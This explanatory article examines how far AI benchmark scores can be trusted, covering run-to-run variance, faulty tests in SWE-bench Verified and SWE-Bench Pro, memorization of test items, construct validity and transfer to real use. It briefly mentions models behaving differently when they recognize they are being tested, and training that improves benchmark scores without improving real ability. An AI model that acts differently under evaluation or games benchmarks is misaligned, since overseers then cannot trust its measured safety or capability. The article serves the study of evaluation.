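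The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of item difficulties. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that the narrower intervals are valid only if the analysis is well specified. A firm that has tested one model once on each item has little to gain from a GLMM, because it cannot distinguish a hard item from an unlucky answer. The method makes more sense when there are many models or repeated answers to each item. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses repeated answers and gives each prompt its own term in the analysis, so that several answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence.

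### Why the same agent gets different scores

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. In agents the effect builds up, because one different word early on can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect by running three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. They ran every setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

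The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. An agent based on DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with runs ranging from 31.6% to 37.0%. The standard deviation between those runs was 1.5 points, while the formula for independent items gives a total standard error of about 2.1 points for one run, so roughly half of the variance came from the agent's inconsistency between runs and half from the choice of tasks. If a developer runs an old and a new version once each, a three-point gain may not reflect any real improvement.

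Repeated runs reduce this noise, but detecting small differences takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from the same experiment that it takes about nine runs to detect a difference of two points and about 36 to detect one point. Repetition also can't remove the variance in an estimate of generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of items. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, answering each item twice cuts the variance by a third, answering it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

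Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely next word, but this doesn't make scores much more stable. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause differences, and in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues the runs varied about as much as before. Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score on the simpler of the two scaffolds fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a score obtained this way is a poor guide to how the agent performs as people normally run it.

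An average can be stable even when individual results are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five identical runs gave an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

Two assistants could both score 90.8% even if one always fails the same 92 items and the other has a 90.8% chance of getting each item right. If the firm tried each item five times, the consistent assistant would get 90.8% of the items right all five times, and the erratic one only about 62%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that only fixed failures allow a targeted remedy. The firm could work out what the 92 items have in common and send similar requests to its staff, but with the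 erratic assistant it wouldn't know which requests to send.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task's value is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The firm's consistent assistant would get 1 and the erratic one about 0.67.

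One study ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, an earlier relative of the telephone-company test. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, a combined measure that also covers sensitivity to rewording and calibration (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results), though calibration improved noticeably. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks and one scaffold per benchmark, and its newest models date from April and May 2026, so it doesn't settle how consistent the latest agents are. Five runs also slightly overstate an agent's consistency, since a few runs can agree by chance.

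The same agent can look strong or weak depending on how the tester counts repeated attempts. With the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, has a similar spread over three attempts at its easy tasks, with 39.6% on average, 56.3% at least once and 21.9% every time. A buyer whose staff can check the output and try again may care about the highest figure. The firm's customers get one answer, so the firm may care more about the share of tasks solved every time.

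### Items and graders that are wrong

More items and more runs reduce random error, but they don't correct mistakes in the test itself. Suppose 40 of the firm's 1,000 items have answer keys that mark correct replies wrong, and the model fails all 40. It got 908 of the other 960 right, or 94.6%, so the reported score of 90.8% is nearly four points too low. As with biased selection, a larger benchmark with the same share of bad keys would be just as far off.

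A benchmark can have errors in a large share of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the sound tasks, the agents' accuracy was considerably higher and their confidence also appeared better calibrated. An agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

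The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the model a real project's code and a description of a problem, and the model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. OpenAI published this set in 2024 after having three experts check each candidate task. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the task description.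 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

Faults like these lower scores because the tests reject correct fixes. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. o3 usually solved the 362 tasks that were not audited, so few of them can have tests that reject correct fixes. They could still have tests that accept bad fixes, which an audit of failures cannot find. Brand and Denain had already warned that a fix could pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, and project maintainers would not have accepted many of the passing solutions they reviewed for METR (2026).

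Brand and Denain had been "confident" in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated. Their estimate seems to differ from OpenAI's partly because the two groups used different numbers of tasks and reviewers, and partly because they disagreed about what a competent engineer should be able to infer. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. Scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, so some of the earlier failures were evidently due to the testing setup and not to the models.

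OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all the public tasks) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

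This time, the faults could make scores too low or too high. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions lower scores, while some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, which can raise them. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The net effect is unclear. The best published pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones. By the agents' count, at least 56 did. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and others to good guesses about unstated requirements. The model may also have already seen the answer.

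### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, generally raises scores. Suppose 200 of the firm's 1,000 items had leaked and the model got 198 of them right and 710 of the other 800. Its score on those 800, 88.8%, is the better estimate for requests it hasn't seen, provided the leaked items weren't easier to begin with. The effects of a leak and a set of bad answer keys can partly cancel out, and neither problem can be detected from the total score alone.

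OpenAI first noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A test that unfairly requires a particular name is easy to pass for a model trained on the original solution. If recall explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the score, but a model can sometimes infer a name from a project's conventions.

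To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and tried different ways of getting the model to reproduce it. A separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Google's model could do so when given only a task's ID.

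This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks are affected or how much the exposure raised scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro. Even so, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 carried a note about evidence of memorization beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

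Attempts to measure the effect have been less convincing. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, and found 13.8% of them online together with their answers. They estimated the resulting gain at about four points by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

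In another experiment, they reworded 100 questions to refer to key subjects indirectly, and average accuracy across six older models fell by 7.0 points. Memorization could cause such a drop, but so could harder or less clear wording. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall.

Developers can remove exact copies of test items from their training data, but this can miss paraphrases, discussions of the problem, fragments of solutions, and training text that other models have generated from any of these (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*).

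### Private and newly written tests

The obvious remedy is to write new items and keep them secret. OpenAI now favors this approach, though it admits that it takes a lot of resources. It cites its own benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. New grading criteria can help even without secrecy. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) builds on the method used for the first version of its coding benchmark, in which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for judging whether a change is good enough to merge. This should reduce the number of arbitrary tests, but nobody will know by how much until someone audits the benchmark.

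Private tests tend to be small because they are expensive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a ten-task benchmark built on code the company licensed from other businesses, so the solutions aren't on the public internet. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, which fits 31 successes in 80 if the 640 published attempts were divided evenly among the eight setups. Treating those 80 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about ±11 points. If the model always succeeded or always failed on a given task, the margin would be closer to ±30, and with ten tasks even that is only a rough guide. A large public benchmark with some contamination could well be more accurate than this one for a question about business software in general.

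Keeping a benchmark secret also leaves its bad items uncorrected and makes it harder for outsiders to find them. Brand and Denain could inspect SWE-bench Verified because anyone can download it, and OpenAI could audit the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro because they are public. Ganhotra gives examples of secret benchmarks from product launches. In one, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it. An outsider can't tell whether 3% or 30% of its tasks are broken. A developer that writes, runs and grades its own secret test also has an interest in the result, which is one reason to have an independent body hold the data, as NIST does in its new program.

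Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including one from an internal benchmark, come with an audit trail. The trail would report what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the makers did to detect leaks, and how the model scored on any cleaner subset. Makers could report most of this without revealing the items. OpenAI's audits fall short of the proposal in one easily fixed respect. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, even though the tasks are already public. With those verdicts, anyone could drop the broken tasks and recalculate the score of every model whose task-by-task results are published.

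## Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark can be large, private and free of wrong answer keys and still measure something other than the ability in its name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a simple case in bAbI, a set of short question-answering tasks. They told each model to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as the way from the office to the garden, and the answer key required both steps ("west north"). Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 questions wrong. A model that knew the route would fail if it followed the instruction, so the score on these questions had little to do with finding routes. Desai and colleagues noticed the problem and dropped the benchmark from their analysis.

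The firm runs the same risk when it treats 90.8% as a measure of customer-service skill. Nobody can observe the skill itself and compare it with the score, so the evidence for construct validity has to be indirect.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows whether a test's items cover the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how a model performs with larger numbers. This is a gap if the benchmark is presented as a measure of mathematical ability, but not if it is presented as a measure of skill at AIME problems.

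Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Two benchmarks meant to measure whether models refuse dangerous requests should rank 50 models in roughly the same order. If they don't, at least one may be measuring something else, or their makers may mean different things by "refusal".

For discriminant evidence, researchers check that a test's scores don't correlate too closely with measures of a different construct. If a test of political bias ranked models exactly as an algebra test does, the bias test would probably be measuring general ability.

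Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome measured separately. The firm could try several assistants and see whether those with higher benchmark scores close more requests without the customer writing back. Psychologists call this predictive validity if the outcome comes later than the test, and concurrent validity if both come at about the same time.

### What psychologists mean by a construct

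These distinctions come from psychology, where people had argued for decades about what intelligence and personality tests measure. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, set out the reasoning and made the term "construct validity" famous.

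They imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further explanation. But if the questionnaire's author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead, and more evidence is then needed. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense each student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The anxiety interpretation now looks much more plausible than the ambition one.

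Cronbach and Meehl called the background theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. To validate a test of "reasoning" this way, AI researchers would have to commit to some laws. They might propose that a model that reasons well loses little accuracy when the names in a puzzle change, and loses more as the number of steps grows. If the test's scores repeatedly contradicted these laws, the researchers would have to revise the laws or stop calling it a test of reasoning.

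The people who use a construct also have to accept roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist counts only open assaults as aggression and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggression persuades the first that it doesn't. People disagree about "safety" in the same way. Some call a model safe if it won't explain how to make explosives, while others also expect it to help a chemistry teacher.

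Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. Every test combines a trait with a method, such as a questionnaire or an observer's rating, and both affect the score, so they proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method.

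Many published tests did badly by this standard. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. (The word-association test was also unreliable, which would have lowered that figure.) The children evidently gave classmates they liked good marks for nearly everything. Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. As Campbell and Fiske put it, a test can fail because its correlations with other tests are too high.

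In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed a unified view of validity. He treated content, correlations and outcomes as kinds of evidence for or against a particular interpretation of a score, rather than as separate types of validity, and he included the consequences of using the test in the judgment. The definition of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues borrowed from the professional testing standards belongs to this tradition. It implies that nobody can validate a "safety benchmark" once and for all. Good evidence that a benchmark identifies models that refuse to help with weapons may be of little use to a school that wants to know whether a model is safe for children.

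Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought validity theory had become too complicated. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests establish neither condition, so Borsboom et al. want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score.

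This standard is hard for a test of reasoning to meet. When GPT-5.2 solved a coding task by recalling a parameter name from a later version of Django, its answer was right, but memory had contributed to a score that people read as skill. For safety, it is doubtful that the attribute even exists. Whether an answer about drug doses is safe depends on who asks and what they do with it, so there may be no single property inside the model that could be called safety. A narrower attribute, such as a tendency to refuse requests for weapon designs, could plausibly exist and cause scores.

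One way to avoid these questions is to define the construct as whatever the test measures. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), describes this position, called operationalism, under which "intelligence" means only the procedure that produces the score. A reasoning benchmark then measures reasoning by definition, but the label gives no reason to expect that the model will do well on any other test of reasoning, which is what readers usually take it to mean. The thesis criticizes the nomological networks that psychologists actually have almost as strongly, calling them "nomological sketchwork", and AI researchers have, if anything, less developed networks to work with.

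Ramminger and Jacobs note in *Primacy of theory* that Cronbach and Meehl and the 2004 paper, despite their dispute, both treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement. The two accounts still call for different research, the first into correlations and the second into causes. Correlations are easy to collect in AI, since anyone with enough computing power can run 50 models on 50 tests. Causes may also be easier to study in AI than in people, because an experimenter can change one detail of a question and put it to the same model again, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt.

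### How AI researchers took up the idea

AI researchers adopted the vocabulary that sociologists and psychologists use for measurement largely through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that many harmful systems rest on a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. For example, a system meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime may instead predict whether the police will arrest that person again. Raji and colleagues published their criticism of general benchmarks in the same year.

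Wallach and colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure for evaluating generative AI, based on a framework from political science. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains its four levels using mathematical ability as an example. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by the term. An engineer may care about accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may care about how models differ from people. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition that the evaluators choose for their purpose. The third is the measurement instrument they build to fit that definition, and the fourth is the measurements it produces.

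In the firm's case, the background concept is good customer service. The systematized concept might be "settles the request according to company policy without needless questions". The instrument is the 1,000 items with their scoring rule, and the measurement is 90.8%. Writing down the systematized concept helps separate disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. A manager who thinks good service includes a friendly tone disagrees with the definition, so changing the answer key won't resolve the disagreement.

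### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of how far benchmark makers follow such advice. They started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening titles and abstracts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522. From these, 29 experts kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 articles, the model kept eight of the nine that people considered relevant and two that they didn't.

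One expert read each article and answered a long list of questions about the phenomenon it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. For 46 articles, picked at random, a second expert answered the questions independently. The two experts agreed 68% of the time on average. Bean and colleagues also give a figure that allows for lucky agreement, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

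Here *k* is the number of possible answers. The result is about 0 for people who answer at random and 1 for people who always agree. Agreement averaged a moderate 0.52 over 30 questions but was much lower for several of the most important ones.

| Finding about the 445 benchmarks | Share | Reviewers' agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 54% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested | about half of definitions | 49% | 0.32 |
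| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 32% | 0.15 |
| Includes items chosen for convenience | 27% or 39% | 38% | 0.12 |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% | 0.31 |
| Uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | not given | not given |

Two of these shares are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its text puts contested definitions at 47.8%, but its tally has 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, or 53% contested. One passage reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%, but a later passage gives the total as 27.0%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, repeats the 27%. That figure fits the way the original paper reports its other sampling methods, but the wording of the first passage points to 39%.

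The low agreement makes the exact percentages hard to rely on. Two experts who read the same article agreed on whether it defined its phenomenon barely more often than if each had guessed at random. Their disagreement is also a sign of how vague the articles are, since a precise definition should be easy to recognize. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, because a reader can usually see whether an article reports error bars.

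The articles also offered very little criterion evidence. Bean and colleagues write that 31.2% of them compared their results with a more realistic setting. Judging by their tally, though, most of these were 119 benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic, and only 23, or about 5% of all the articles, made an actual comparison. An example would be comparing a model's scores on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors at work.

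Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that a lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark can measure its construct well even if its makers never tried to show that it does. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues find GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for the claim that a model can solve such problems. They add that contamination has probably raised scores over time and that the makers of GSM8K did not analyze the models' errors. They also want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish, including many of those in today's product launches.

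### Testing whether benchmarks agree

Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark makers wrote, while a September 2026 study by Desai and colleagues examined patterns in models' scores. With 53 models run on 56 benchmarks, it is the broadest attempt so far to apply Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to AI. Seventeen of the benchmarks are presented as tests of capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization), and the other 39 as tests of some aspect of safety, such as bias, privacy or refusal of harmful requests.

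Benchmark makers describe similar aims in different words, so the researchers first sorted the benchmarks under shared labels. For example, they put a benchmark that measures "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than middling ones, and four more, including bAbI, on which the ranking seemed to depend on answer format, which left 48.

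For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. It is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Benchmarks with the same capability label generally ranked the models similarly, but those with the same safety label often didn't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

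A second analysis used the answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. As in Keller and colleagues' mixed model, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a model's ability *θ* and an item's difficulty *b*:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

For every pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities shouldn't improve the predictions much. The researchers scored the predictions by how often they gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this score by an average of 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability label and 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety label. Both gains are small, but the gain for safety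 is nearly three times as large.

The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but Campbell and Fiske also required tests of the same trait to agree more closely than tests of different traits, and these benchmarks failed that requirement. With summarization excluded, two capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as closely, on average, as two with the same label. In the item analysis, separate abilities helped by 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were about reasoning. A buyer who reads that a model is strong at reasoning but weaker at knowledge has reason to doubt the claim if it rests on benchmarks like these.

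Desai and colleagues' test setup may have contributed to this result. They limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and told the models to reply only with a letter. Some of the newer models reason before they answer, but most of the 53 had no room to work through a logic problem in writing. Scores on a reasoning test given this way may depend more on what a model already knows. The study also includes few recent leading models. However, eight of its nine main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, and the ninth was in the same direction but less certain.

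The researchers stress that safety benchmarks can show low agreement without being flawed, because tests of a concept with many sides need not agree. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and would still be useful if those signs were unrelated. "Safety" could be a similar sum. If so, the weak correlations show that no benchmark can stand in for the others, and a developer who reports only one has left most of the concept untested.

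A single test of refusal can be misleading. Some benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would get full marks. Others penalize models for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues count this as a success, because researchers created the second kind to capture something the first misses. But one trait, a general readiness to refuse, could raise scores on the first kind and lower them on the second.

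### When the format matters more than the topic

Campbell and Fiske warned that scores reflect the method as well as the trait, and Desai and colleagues found signs of this in tests of bias. If benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate things, two tests of gender bias should agree more than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations within a benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks about the same group. The schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates showed a similar pattern, but here another possible explanation is that "gender bias" isn't one thing.

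A broader test compared how well topic and scoring format predicted whether benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed with each other. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14 for topic. When the researchers classified format only by whether a benchmark used another language model as a judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the influence of topic disappeared.

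This second result is weaker than it looks, because topic and format almost entirely overlap in the comparison. According to the paper's own list, every benchmark that uses a language model as judge is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark uses a different method. That benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks, which is informative but only one case. Separating the two influences properly would require writing the same refusal items in several formats, and doing the same for reasoning, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

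### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the text doesn't include that information. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at noticing that it lacks information.

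BBQ produces both a bias score and an accuracy score, but developers usually report accuracy. Desai and colleagues compared the accuracy ranking with other benchmarks, ignoring the sign of the correlations. The average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier statistical analysis by other researchers had also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests.

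In a second bias test, from the DecodingTrust suite, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect actual inequality more accurately may therefore score worse. The test's ranking of models also followed knowledge benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks, but in reverse, so models that did better on knowledge tended to do worse on this test.

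Both results arise partly because bias benchmarks agree so little with one another. The reasoning benchmarks correlate closely, so almost any test that draws on general ability will correlate more strongly with them than with the bias tests. A bias test can therefore fail the comparison easily. BBQ accuracy is still a doubtful measure of bias, because the items themselves show why better reasoning would raise the score. A new model that outscores its predecessor may have fewer prejudices or may just read more carefully, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues list two releases, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, for which BBQ was the only bias benchmark the developer reported.

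*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, found that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score, so a developer could present gains in general capability as progress on safety. The newer study offers modest support for this finding. For benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior, correlations with capability benchmarks were on average 0.04 higher than correlations with benchmarks for other safety concepts. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, meaning that more capable models tended to look less safe.

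Such a correlation isn't always a defect. WMDP, one of the benchmarks for unsafe behavior, asks about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and models with more general knowledge would be expected to have more of this kind too. In the study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers scored refusals as wrong answers. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacked dangerous knowledge or that it had it but refused to answer. The difference matters because, in the second case, someone who found a way around the refusals could get the knowledge.

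### When prediction is enough

An engineer might reply that if benchmark scores predict how many customer requests an assistant will resolve, the firm can use them without caring whether they reflect "customer-service skill" or anything else. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this for many practical purposes. They wrote that an employer has no interest in whether workers can arrange blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer does care about. They also quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who thought it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome it predicts.

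The argument is sound when the firm has good outcome data and conditions stay the same, but the data are often sparse. Suppose the firm has tried eight assistants and found a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark score and share of requests resolved. With eight cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the benchmark could be an excellent guide or a poor one.

The outcome may also be a worse measure than the test. If the firm counts a request as resolved when the customer doesn't write back, it also counts the requests of customers who gave up. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the first intelligence tests gained acceptance because they agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and how psychologists later came to trust the tests more than the teachers. Someone who disputes an outcome measure in this way is relying on a construct, an idea of what it should measure.

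New situations cause the most trouble. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counselor often has to predict behavior in situations no study has covered, and can do so only from a general understanding of the trait. The firm faces the same problem if it starts selling insurance, or if a developer releases a model that works differently from the eight the firm has tried.

Training can also break a correlation that used to hold. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test remains a good measure of intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. Similarly, some of the training developers give their models makes them better at the job, and some only makes them better at the benchmark. The firm can't tell from last year's results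 for eight assistants which kind of training the next one has had. To judge that before deployment, it needs to know what abilities a model needs to answer the items correctly, and whether there is an easier way to pass.

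## Whether test performance carries over to use

Suppose the firm's benchmark has the right mix of requests, few wrong answer keys, and items that require skill at customer service. The assistant could still do worse or better with customers than it did on the test, because the conditions are different.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds under other conditions. If the model still gets about 91% of requests right when real customers type them and it runs on the firm's cheap setting, the result has external validity for that use. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's tasks and setting resemble ordinary use. The firm's benchmark has little ecological validity because every item is one tidy message that includes the order number. Predictive validity, described in the last section, depends on whether assistants with higher scores later resolve more requests.

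A multiple-choice quiz on the firm's returns policy looks nothing like a chat with an annoyed customer, but the assistant that scores highest on it might still be the best one in use. The quiz would then have predictive validity but almost no ecological validity, and a score of 95% would not mean that the assistant settles 95% of requests. A lifelike test can also predict badly, so resemblance to use is a reason to expect good predictions, but they need to be checked.

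### What changes between test and use

| | On the benchmark | In the firm's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An author who knows the answer | A customer who may not know what went wrong |
| What information they give | Everything needed, in one message | Part of it, and some of that may be wrong |
| What counts as success | A match with the answer key | A solved problem and a customer who accepts the solution |
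| What follows an error | A lost point | A wrong refund, a complaint, or a loss nobody notices |
| Whether the system can ask and revise | No | Usually |

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which matters most for claims about safety.

Some of these changes make the work harder, but the chance to ask and revise can make it easier. In the firm's earlier experiment, the model got 95% of requests right when they included the order number and 60% when they didn't. If 40% of customers leave the number out and the assistant guesses, it gets 81% of all requests right. If it asks for the number and nine in ten of those customers supply it, it gets about 94% right. A benchmark of single messages can't show whether an assistant would ask or guess.

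Success is also harder to define in use, because a good answer only helps if someone acts on it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system:

utility = capability after − capability before

The "before" value can be what the person could do before ever using the system, to show lasting change, or what they can do now without its help, to show immediate assistance. A student might write better essays with a chatbot but no better ones without it. Both calculations need a measurement of people without the system, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't provide.

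### Code that passes the tests

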